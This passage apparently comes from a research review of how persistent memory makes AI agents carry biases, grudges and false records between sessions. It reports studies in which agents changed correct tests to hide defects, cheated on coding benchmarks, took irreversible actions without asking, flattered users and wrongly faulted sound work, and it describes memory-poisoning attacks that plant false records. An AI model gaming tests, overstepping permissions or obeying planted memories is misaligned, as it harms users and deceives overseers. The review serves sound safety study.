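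In the experiment closest to a conflict, frustrated users described setbacks, such as a failed exam or a report that somebody had approved without checking, in ten different messages. They blamed feedback that had let their errors through. They were tired of reassurance and wanted correction. Each model wrote ten notes from these conversations. One by Opus 4.7 included the line "Rigor over reassurance" and an instruction to flag any leap or vague claim. The agent then reviewed 40 sound arguments that the user claimed to have written.

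Two models used as judges had confirmed that all 40 of these arguments were sound. Without memory, Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw in about 1% of them. With the notes, it did so in about 60%, Sonnet 5 in 65%, Fable 5 in 54% and Opus 4.8 in 46%. None of the Claude models had exceeded 4% without memory. GPT-5.6 became only slightly more critical with the notes. These rates exclude reviews that only raised doubts.

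One argument was that a company should serve existing and new customers at the same time instead of choosing between them. Opus 4.7 praised the writer for rejecting a false dichotomy when it had no memory, but with a note about rigour in memory, it called the same move a straw man because nobody had proposed choosing.

The users had asked for strictness, but strictness should not lead an agent to report flaws that aren't there. Another test suggests that the agents became biased against the user's work in particular. The researchers showed each agent two poems and told it that the user had written one of them. The poem attributed to the user was the stronger one. Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem in 55% of pairs without memory and in 24% with rigour notes. An agent that applied a stricter standard to both poems should still have preferred the stronger one.

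The notes also led all five Claude models to give lower grades to strong solutions to math olympiad problems. Human graders had given one of these proofs full marks. Sonnet 4.6 marked this proof down with six of its ten notes, but never in ten attempts without a note.

Other users described a painful event and asked for kindness, and notes from those conversations tended to bias the models in the user's favour. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem in 55% of pairs where it was the weaker one, up from 21%, and missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. The effect was less consistent than that of the rigour notes, which shifted the Claude models' judgements against the user in all 15 comparisons, while kindness notes shifted them in the user's favour in 14 of 20. One likely reason is that about 92% of the rigour notes contained an explicit rule for judging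 the user's work, compared with about 48% of the kindness notes.

The false criticism meets most of the conditions for a carried conflict. It affected an identifiable person in a later session, the same agent behaved better without the note, and the user was worse off. But there was no conflict, because the users were complaining about other people's feedback and had asked for a tougher reader. The experiment shows that a note about someone can make an agent find fault with that person's sound work, but not whether a note about an insult would do the same.

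### How a note comes to cover too much

Liang and colleagues describe two ways an agent can overgeneralise from an event. In write-time overgeneralisation, the agent saves a memory that is broader than the event. In read-time overgeneralisation, it applies a memory to cases its wording doesn't cover.

Let *H* be the history of the original session and sc(*H*), its scope, the set of situations in which the lesson of that session is justified. For a memory *m*, sc(*m*) is the set of situations its wording covers, and sc_π(*m*) is the set in which agent π actually acts on it. Write-time overgeneralisation means that

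sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

An overbroad note covers at least one situation that the session does not justify. Suppose the agent acts on the memory without justification in a situation *x*, so that *x* ∈ sc_π(*m*) \ sc(*H*). If *x* ∈ sc(*m*), the agent is following an overbroad note. If *x* ∉ sc(*m*), the agent has applied the note to a situation it does not cover, which is read-time overgeneralisation. A raw transcript is the history itself, so sc(*m*) = sc(*H*), and any unjustified action it causes must be a read-time error.

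The same mechanism could operate in a quarrel, though the study tested no hostile notes. For example, a maintainer, X, might reject an agent's patch because the project accepts code only from people. An accurate note would read "X refused this patch under a humans-only rule", and would apply to patches for that project for as long as the rule stands. If the agent instead writes "X is hostile to AI contributors", the note also applies to X's bug reports, questions and work on other projects.

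An agent that follows the broad note literally will be guarded with X in all of these situations. If a fraction *p* of its later dealings with X are patches that fall under the rule, the share of dealings in which it is wary without good reason rises from zero to 1 − *p*. If one dealing in five is such a patch, that share is 80%.

A read-time error could happen even with the accurate note, and inspecting the note would not reveal it. Suppose that months later, the agent's owner asks it to review some of X's code. The agent might read about the humans-only rule, infer that X dislikes agents, and look harder for faults.

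In another of the study's experiments, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, and the agents very often made errors when they wrote this down. A model acting as judge rated the scope of 599 of the resulting notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average. In one session, a user told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking, and the agent wrote, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts with that note loaded, and never without it.

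Narrow wording gave little protection. Notes rated at the middle level of breadth or below still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. So even if an operator persuaded an agent to write only fair and precise notes about X, the agent might still treat X unfairly.

### Notes compared with transcripts

If an agent's notes distort events, giving it the full transcript should help. Liang and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, after the sessions about minor chores, they measured how often agents took an irreversible action without asking the user first. The everyday tasks included cancelling a care visit and applying a batch of benefit decisions.

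The other setting concerned cheating. In ten sessions, the agent repaired software tests that really were out of date. It then met a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The researchers counted how often it changed the test so that the defect no longer showed. The rates are in per cent:

| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | Transcript | Note | Hid the defect: no memory | Transcript | Note |
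|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Notes did more harm than transcripts in nine of the ten comparisons, which supports the idea that a transcript is the fairest record of a refusal. But transcripts still made Sonnet 4.6 act without asking in a third of everyday tasks. On batch tasks, where the agent applied a list of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for several models.

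Stronger models were not reliably safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only four percentage points. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hardly changed on that benchmark and did well in the table. However, it wrongly criticised more than half of the sound arguments after reading rigour notes. So a model that resists one kind of note may still be swayed by another, and good results on permissions are weak evidence of how it would handle notes on people.

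The researchers designed the tasks to expose the failure, and five of the six models come from one company, so these rates are not estimates of how often the failure happens in everyday use.

### Siding with the user

Much of an agent's memory concerns its own user, and the best-documented bias favours that user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on PersistBench, which has 200 samples for leakage between domains, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. Another 200 test memory-induced sycophancy, where the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs or self-image when it should answer objectively. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates on both, at 4% and 59%, while three models failed every sycophancy sample.

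Two features of the benchmark make these figures look worse than ordinary use would. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the hard ones. They also drew three responses to each sample and counted a failure if any one of them was bad. If each response to a sample fails with probability *p*, at least one of three fails with probability

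1 − (1 − *p*)³

This equals 53% when *p* is about 22%. Samples differ in difficulty, which pushes the average up, so the median model probably answered the leakage questions badly between 22% and 53% of the time. The same reasoning gives a range of 72% to 98% for sycophancy, which is still very high.

The memories clearly contributed to the failures. Swapping memories at random between samples reduced leakage failures by a factor of between 2 and 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. Leakage was worst, at 61%, when memories about education affected answers about health. The model also commonly applied the user's characteristics to somebody else in a similar position, with a failure rate of 45%.

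PersistBench has no category for disputes, but sycophancy could affect how an assistant handles one. Suppose a user tells an assistant that her brother-in-law cheated her over a loan, and the assistant stores this. Months later, she asks how the family should divide an inheritance. An assistant that defers to her stored beliefs may treat the accusation as fact and recommend terms that disadvantage her brother-in-law, who has never spoken to the assistant and cannot correct it.

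PersistBench supplies ready-made memories, while *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks in which agents write their own. The researchers looked for what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent accepts a user's claim and saves it in a note, then relies on the note in a later chat without access to the original conversation. Claims affected later chats mainly through these notes. When the researchers firmly instructed the agents not to save such claims, the agents' reliance on them fell back to the level in a session-only comparison.

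If accusations work like the claims in this benchmark, an agent could become hostile to someone it has never had a dispute with. It would carry its owner's quarrel into sessions where the owner never mentions it.

### Growing memory and fixed tests

All of these experiments compare an agent with and without certain memories. Behavioural drift, the change in an agent's conduct as its memory grows, is harder to measure because the agent's work changes over the same period. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, demonstrate this problem with real emails from Enron, the American energy company. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one employee's mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001, when Enron was heading for collapse. Safety violations accumulated over the months in a similar pattern whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails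 were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

The same confusion could easily arise with a quarrel. If an agent is curter with a maintainer in August than in May, it may be reacting to notes about their disputes or to curter messages from the maintainer.

To separate the two, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the agent with the same 40 messages as its memory grew. They built the memory from the agent's first 200 interactions, froze it and ran the test, then repeated this with the first 400 interactions, the first 600 and so on. The agent could read its memory during a test but could not add to it, so the memory used in later tests held nothing from earlier ones.

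For a memory design *a*, a test message *x* and a history of *ℓ* interactions, they set *U*ₐ(*x*, *ℓ*) to 1 if three things were true: the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved records. Otherwise it was 0. The memory-induced violation rate is the average over the set of test messages, *T*:

*q*ₐ(*ℓ*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ *U*ₐ(*x*, *ℓ*), summed over all *x* in *T*

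Because *T* never changes, a rise in *q*ₐ must come from the memory or from chance, not from harder or more sensitive messages.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs, including the one from Generative Agents, in two simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, and on Enron mailboxes. In the simulated offices, the rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search broadly through old records, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a short-term design that favours recent ones. Shuffling the interactions usually left the upward trend in place, so the amount and content of memory mattered more than the order. The researchers chose test messages that had already caused trouble in a pilot, but a random set showed the same trend at lower rates.

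The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model judged which responses were unsafe. Human reviewers agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases it had labelled as memory-induced. It also wrongly flagged 17% of safe responses when the agent had memory, but only 5% when it had none. The researchers argue that such errors raise all the rates equally and so cannot create a trend, but the gap between those two figures gives some reason to doubt this. If false alarms also become more common as the agent retrieves more, the judge's errors account for part of the measured rise.

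A second experiment, which used OpenClaw and a similar program, SeClaw, avoids this problem. The researchers planted unique strings in place of passwords and searched the agents' output for them, so they needed no judge. The agents did 20 ordinary developer tasks, each with a saved note on how to carry it out. When that note was alone in memory, no agent exposed a password. When the researchers added 20,000 tokens of notes about routine, unrelated work (a token is a word or part of one), agents exposed passwords in 2 to 7 of the 20 tasks, depending on the model and the program. No agent remarked that anything was wrong. The added notes were harmless, so the researchers suspect that a large memory draws attention away from safety instructions and makes handling passwords seem routine.

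There is good evidence of behavioural drift, but it concerns leaks and unauthorised promises more than hostility. The judge's instructions list hostile language under "appropriateness", a category that also covers incomplete answers and the wrong tone. People checked 855 responses with memory and placed 16 in that category, but the study does not report how many of those were hostile.

Two of the errors would still matter in a quarrel. In one Enron example, an agent used an old postcode from memory although the current email thread contained the correction. In another, a summary of two people's severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, led the agent to promise a third person £20,000. In the same way, an agent could keep applying a rule that a maintainer had dropped, or combine two maintainers' refusals into a belief about a third maintainer.

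### What would count as hostile drift

An agent would show hostile drift if it treated a person worse as its record of their disputes grew. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested for this.

A direct test would need a real dispute between the agent and a person in one session, which the agent would record in its own note. In later sessions, the agent would get tasks in which treating that person fairly doesn't depend on the dispute, such as assessing a sound bug report from them. Researchers would repeat the same tasks with the agent's memory frozen after one, five and twenty disputes. They would have to avoid counting reasonable caution as unfair treatment.

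The comparison would also need more than an empty memory, because the password experiment shows that even irrelevant notes can change what an agent does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether stored traits such as impatience degrade the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. It compared no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and counted drift only if the biased memories did significantly more damage than the neutral ones. A test of hostile drift could likewise use neutral notes about X of the same length.

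It would need a stranger, Y, too, because a quarrelsome memory might make an agent harsher with everyone. Let *h*(*c*, X) be how often the agent treats X unfairly when it has conflict notes about X, and *h*(*n*, X) how often it does so with neutral notes. The part of the effect that is aimed at X is

*D* = [*h*(*c*, X) − *h*(*n*, X)] − [*h*(*c*, Y) − *h*(*n*, Y)]

As a made-up example, suppose conflict notes raise unfair treatment of X from 10% to 30% and of Y from 10% to 15%. Then *D* is the 20-point rise for X minus the 5-point rise for Y, or 15 percentage points. The 5 points common to both reflect worse treatment of people in general, which a line such as "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's persona file might also produce. If there were hostile drift, *D* would grow with the number of disputes.

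Like the repeated games, several other studies have part of this design.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a user with a harmless request became more and more insulting over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the exchange unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did so and always offered further help, but it worked on the task in only 7 of its 48 final replies, while Grok 4.5 kept working in 44. Models therefore already differ greatly in how they treat someone who is abusing them, but most of this is withdrawal and arguably self-protection. The study also doesn't show whether memory changes how an agent treats someone later, because each conversation stood alone. That could be tested by having the user return the next day with a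 polite request to an agent that had kept a note of the first conversation.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena et al., 2026) tested whether earlier rudeness affects later answers. It gave five older models a polite history, an impolite one or none, and scored their answers for qualities such as coherence and readability. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.613 with no history and 0.578 after an impolite one. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored higher after an impolite history than with none, and in Spanish, Claude scored highest after rudeness. The effects were small and inconsistent, and the history stayed in the context window rather than in persistent memory. The scores also measure the quality of the text more than the treatment of the user, since a coherent answer could still refuse a fair request.

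In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a friend's betrayal, a colleague taking credit for an idea and a family dispute over money. When the software selected memories by relevance and then ranked the emotional ones by intensity, it retrieved 9.3 of the 10 that mattered most to the conflict, compared with 5.0 when it ranked them by similarity alone. Human raters scored the agents' responses for naturalness, appropriateness and similar qualities, and their scores did not differ significantly between the memory designs. The study did not measure whether the agents treated the friend or the colleague worse.

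*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes an experiment that injected biased stories into three commercial or open-source memory systems and tracked how neutral the agents' decisions remained. Another model wrote the stories, so any bias that followed was planted rather than formed through the agent's own interactions.

In some simulations, lasting resentment is a design goal. *Sentipolis* (2026) scores simulated characters on whether they show "lingering irritation" towards particular people, and whether those described as grudge-holders stay angry for longer. A neutral response after earlier strong feeling can count as a failure, termed "emotional amnesia" in the scoring guide. This makes sense for characters in a social simulation. If an agent that scores well by this standard holds grudges, it does so only because its developers wanted it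 to.

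## Can a false record of a quarrel be planted or passed on?

Suppose the agent's memory contains the line "iduarte called my owner a fraud on 4 May", but Ines Duarte never wrote anything of the kind. When the agent next works on her library, the line enters the context window just as a true one would, and the model has no recollection of 4 May to compare it with. The response to the prompt [*M* ‖ *q*] depends on the text of *M*, so a false line has the same effect as a true one unless something else in the prompt contradicts it or the agent checks it.

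A false record of a quarrel could enter an agent's memory in four ways. The agent may misread an event or attribute a real one to the wrong person. Another agent may pass on hearsay. Or an outsider may plant the record, which security researchers call memory poisoning.

### Misreadings and mistaken identity

An agent can write a false record without anyone lying to it. In the test-repair experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of Sonnet 5's notes contained an instruction to apply the same fix every time. The agent was then given a correct test that had exposed a faulty fraud check, which flagged a payment only if every warning sign was present. Sonnet 5 rewrote the test with each of six such notes in memory, but without memory it left the test's expected values alone in all 12 sessions. The repairs in the notes had all happened, but the rule Sonnet 5 drew from them was false. The invented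 note that Duarte blocks AI contributors is false in the same way.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

An agent can mistake one person for another if they share a name or if their records are kept in the same store. If a different person uses the handle "iduarte" on a chat server, a keyword search will return the note about the maintainer. A company that keeps memories of all its customers in one store runs a related risk. Lin and colleagues cite MemLeak, a study with synthetic users, which traced leaks of private information to searches that returned another user's entries. If such an entry recorded that a customer had been abusive, the agent could hold that against a different customer.

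### Hearsay that hardens into fact

People usually mark a rumour with words like "apparently" or "I heard that", but memory software may remove them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both products always turned these remarks into a flat statement that Alice had an administrator's clearance, while a store that kept the conversation word for word never did.

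Kwon then had five models decide on Alice's requests for access, with different versions of the claim in memory. Her true clearance was viewer, the lowest level. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of her requests, a figure that depends on the mix of requests in the test. When the memory attributed the claim to a user, the rate fell substantially in only one model, to 47%. When the memory described her as "probably" an administrator, two models wrongly granted none of her requests and the other three wrongly granted between 24% and 40%. The word "reportedly" gave little protection, because most models treated it like a flat assertion.

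*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent should treat its own observations differently from the claims of an untrusted agent. Kwon's scenarios were artificial and several of the models were old, but the results fell far short of that standard, because the models responded mainly to how confident the text sounded. The charge of credential theft against Ash in *Agents of Chaos* was probably hearsay too, and it was worded without any doubt.

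A record can also become false after the agent writes it. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator, but lost that status in a session the agent never saw. With mem0 the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests, and with LangMem 75%. When the correction came up in the same session as the original remark, the agent granted none. A record of a quarrel could become outdated in the same way. If Duarte apologises to the agent's owner by phone, the agent's memory still contains only the insult.

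The wrong decisions stopped when Kwon gave three of the models an official directory to check the memory against. Unlike real sources, the directory was always right. For a quarrel, the original GitHub thread could serve the same purpose if it is still online and the agent opens it.

### What the poisoning studies measured

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter on office assistants that handle email and calendar invitations. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content and later acted on about 60%. In the running example, the agent stores a false change of email address for a named colleague and later sends that colleague's mail to a stranger.

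Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about the user that enter through a document or web page and lie dormant until a later conversation. They measured each stage separately:

- **Storage.** GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of those aimed at its conversation but only 6.5% of those aimed at its actions.
- **Retrieval.** A request on a related subject brought the memory back at least 90% of the time, and an unrelated request did so at most 18% of the time.
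- **Use.** With the memory in context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks and in 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, examined what happens when malicious content is already in the files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In an initial exploration, they had tried to make the agents overwrite their own memory files by showing them outside content, and found that this did not easily work. They give no success rate for those attempts. For the main study they put the content in the files themselves, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agents obeyed, in per cent of ten trials:

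| Model | Exposed a private key | Installed a flawed package | Recommended a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 accepted the planted line as legitimate but never ran the installation, so its zero for the package doesn't indicate caution. In one case it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, which loads at the start of every session.

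An agent can refuse to obey a planted line and still leave it in memory. Opus 4.7 identified the credit-card rule as planted and ignored it, but tended to ask the user about deleting it rather than delete it. After further sessions, the rule was still in the file in nine cases out of ten. A weaker model might then read the same file and obey the rule. MJ Rathbun's operator switched that agent between models from several companies, so one model's refusal would not have protected the next.

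If an agent obeys planted content in one session, that content can become more persuasive in another. In a test with repeated sessions, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key 60% of the time at first and 100% later. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code from the first session, which made the second request look normal. Similarly, an agent that snubbed Duarte because of a false record might later find the snub in its notes and treat it as evidence of a real quarrel.

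Planted content can last a long time and come back indirectly. In one case from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, an instruction planted in the first session was still in the agent's always-visible memory before the twentieth. In another, the search selected a harmless fact, and the software added the planted record only because the two were linked. A false story about Duarte could therefore come back during a search for, say, her library's release dates.

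### Why the figures differ

GhostWriter's 98% figure and the failed attempts to overwrite files in *Bad Memory* involve different routes into memory. Most of the designs that Torres and colleagues tested save nearly everything they receive, including malicious emails. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it, lost any of the planted material. Claude Code and Codex appear to give their memory files more protection from outside text.

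Whether an agent stores a false memory depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all of the false memories in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's products, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Sonnet 4.6 resisted best in the main experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues, but stored 24 of 25 false memories in a manual check on Claude's live web interface. The researchers had picked those 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

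Some of the headline figures cover only one stage of the process. The chance that a planted memory changes what an agent does is

*P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved, if stored) × *P*(used, if retrieved)

For Sonnet 4.6 and related agent tasks, the end-to-end success rate is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or just under 4%, although the last factor alone is 60%. The researchers' own end-to-end figures for such tasks range from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across studies because the rate for one stage can be much higher than the rate for the whole attack. One attack in their survey succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the planted memory, but only 35.6% overall.

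How a design presents old records also affects whether the agent acts on them. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, had the lowest activation rates in the GhostWriter tests, between 28% and 63%.

Agents are more likely to follow planted content that looks ordinary. Opus 4.7 never exposed the private key, but it installed the flawed package in nine out of ten trials because the instruction looked like normal project set-up. A false record of an insult could look ordinary too, since an agent might plausibly have written a note about a rude comment.

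### Could it turn an agent against a person?

The attackers in these studies mostly wanted data, purchases or slanted advice. An exception is *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), in which Seo, Choi and colleagues found that planted opinions on a topic influenced an agent's later answers about it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives an example about a named person, Bob, but the false record helps him. A help-desk agent reads a fake log entry, makes Bob an administrator and records this, and in a later session it trusts his requests more.

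*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether planted memories make agents treat people worse. The researchers put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had each divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 was neutral, and lower columns gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other. In the version where one side's gain equalled the other's loss, agents chose column 4.17 on average when the other group was also made up of agents. When the researchers told them that the other group was human, the average was 6.72 and the bias toward their own group disappeared.

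The researchers then planted in the agents' memories the false belief that the people they were dealing with were not really human. The average column chosen fell to 3.05. Column 3 gave 16 points to a member of the agent's own group and 8 to the supposed human, whereas column 7 gave each of them 12. The average fell much less, from 6.73 to 6.34, in the version where favouritism took about twice as many points from the other side as it added to the agent's own.

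Planting the same belief in the agents' profiles, which resemble persona files, had a weaker effect that faded over repeated rounds, while the effect of the planted memories grew and lasted. So a false record can make agents treat people worse, at least in a points game. But the "humans" were simulated, the bias applied to a whole group, and the false belief was about what they were, not about anything they had done.

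None of these studies planted a false quarrel with a named person and measured how the agent then treated that person, so we can only infer that this is possible. Storing and retrieving such a record would probably be no harder than storing and retrieving a false email address for a colleague, and a distinctive handle would make retrieval easier. However, Pulipaka and colleagues found invented personal attributes harder to plant than commercial preferences, which hints that a quarrel might also be harder to plant, though those attributes described the agent's own user. It is even less certain that the model would act on the record. A model can read a planted instruction and still decline to do harm, as Opus 4.7 did when it refused to expose the key.

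### One record, many agents

A false accusation misleads one agent at a time if each agent keeps its own memory, but when memory is shared, every agent that reads it can act on the accusation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such a public record, including false accusations against particular agents.

In their main game, one agent, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot repay the donor. Each agent alternates between giving and receiving, and a payoff one round later counts for *γ* times as much as one now. After each round, the recipient posts a message about the donor that everyone can read. Suppose that donors help only those with a clean record. A donor that always gives can expect

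−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²)

A donor that refuses saves *c* now but receives no help later, so its total payoff is zero. Giving is therefore worthwhile if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, but only when the messages are true. If a recipient falsely reports a refusal, a donor that gave loses the same future help as one that refused, and no longer has any reason to give.

Six of the eight models never cooperated without messages. With messages, cooperation rates ranged from 60% to 100%. When the researchers added an agent that always refused, the others helped it less and less as criticism of it spread. The researchers thus measured individual reports turning into a general opinion, although the opinion was correct.

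Zhu and colleagues then added two colluding agents that always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The researchers conclude that capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the lies. But the gap in average earnings doesn't show whether any falsely accused agent lost help. An agent that starts a new session with one remembered line about a stranger also has no experience to compare that line with.

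Studies show that harmful content can spread widely between agents. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which an attack that defeats a model's safety training spread through random paired chats in populations of up to a million agents. In a 2026 study they cite, researchers gave agents harmful goals, which the agents could store for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Seo and colleagues point out that studies of spread measure how many agents carry the content, not what any one of them retains. Counting the agents that hold an accusation would likewise not show how they treat the accused.

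Repetition can also make a false record look better supported than it is. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), a study of memory in OpenClaw-style agents, found that the agents were especially easy to influence when several sources appeared to agree. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) describes a test of whether such influence lasts. An agent hears a group agree on a false account, stores a summary, and then answers questions alone using only that summary. The same test would work with a false accusation.

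Suppose an agent begins with a 10% belief that Duarte insulted somebody, and that a report of the insult is three times as likely if it happened as if it didn't. Three independent reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, or 75%. If the three agents reporting it all read the same note, their reports count as one, and the odds should rise only to 3:9, or 25%. The agent cannot tell these cases apart unless the records include their provenance, meaning where each came from, who wrote it and when. Confident wording is a poor substitute for provenance. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), software that judges records by their content places high trust in a planted entry that sounds confident.

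## What would forgetting and decay achieve, and what would they cost?

An agent cannot act on a record, true or false, that never reaches its context window, so the most direct remedy for a carried conflict is to make the agent forget it. But forgetting can also remove information the agent needs, and a record that seems forgotten often remains elsewhere in the memory software.

### Five designs and one refusal

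A developer can stop the agent from storing conflicts, give each record a fixed expiry date, let its weight decay, replace it when the facts change, or delete it when somebody asks. Some of these methods leave the record in storage. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which makes a stored memory less likely to come up, from deletion, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable.

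The table applies the five designs to Ines Duarte's refusal of the agent's date patch. It assumes expiry after 30 days, and decay that halves the record's weight every 30 days, as in OpenClaw's optional setting.

| Design | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage of conflict | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed expiry | Full record | Expired | Expired |
| Gradual decay | 98% of its weight | 50% | 0.02% |
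| Replacement | Full record | Full record, unless her rules have changed | Full record, unless her rules have changed |
| Deletion on request | Full record, unless somebody has asked | Full record, unless somebody has asked | Full record, unless somebody has asked |

An agent that stores no conflicts may offer Duarte the same patch the next day, still without time-zone tests, and waste more of the reviewers' time. A more careful agent would keep the lesson ("date patches for this library need time-zone tests") and drop her name and the insult. But the system would have to recognise a conflict when the agent writes the note, and it could miss a grievance written in neutral words. ChatGPT offers its users a less selective option, the temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat creates no memories, although it can read existing ones if the user has chosen a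 personalised chat. Someone could complain about her brother-in-law there without the assistant storing the accusation.

Expiry periods usually depend on how the software classifies a record. The OpenClaw add-on claw-stack keeps facts about tasks for 7 days, facts about agents for 30 days and personal facts for ever. It would keep Duarte's refusal for a week if it classified it as a fact about a task, but for ever if it classified it as a personal fact.

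Decay can depend on classification too. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model labels each memory when the software stores it, and the label affects how fast it fades. The memory's usefulness at a given age is

*U* = *V* × e^(−*π* × age/*τ*)

where *V* is its starting value, *τ* is a time horizon, and *π* is about 0.05 for stable knowledge and 0.9 for passing details. With a horizon of 30 days for both, stable knowledge keeps 54% of its value after a year and a passing detail keeps 0.002%. "iduarte closed my date patch on 2 March" looks like a passing detail, while "iduarte dislikes AI contributors" looks like stable knowledge. The accurate note could fade and leave the unfounded guess behind.

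*DMF* (2026) measures age in interactions rather than days, on the grounds that a pause in a conversation brings no new information. If an agent with this design sits idle for a year, the refusal is as strong at the end as at the start.

### Decay that recall renews

The best-known forgetting curve for language models comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, a memory system for companion chatbots. They borrowed it from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget quickly at first and more slowly later, and that going over material again slows the loss. The formula is

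*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

*R* is the share of a memory that remains, *t* is the time since the last recall, and *S* is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to zero. Zhong and colleagues do not give a unit for *t*, but days are the natural reading.

If the agent never recalls Duarte's refusal, *R* after three days is e^(−3), or 5%. If it has recalled the refusal four times, *S* is 5, and *R* three days after the last recall is e^(−3/5), or 55%. The last row below covers an agent that wakes every half hour for a day and finds the record each time.

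| Recalls so far | *S* | Left 3 days after the last recall | Left 30 days after the last recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | Practically nothing |
| 4 | 5 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 49 | 94% | 54% |

If an agent goes over a dispute repeatedly in a single day, that could preserve it for months. The disputes that last are the ones the agent keeps revisiting, as with the retrieval score in *Generative Agents*.

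Zhong and colleagues called their model exploratory and highly simplified, but its principle is still in use. In *FadeMem* (January 2026), important memories fade more slowly and each access strengthens them. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping records because the agent uses them often can preserve planted entries while legitimate ones disappear.

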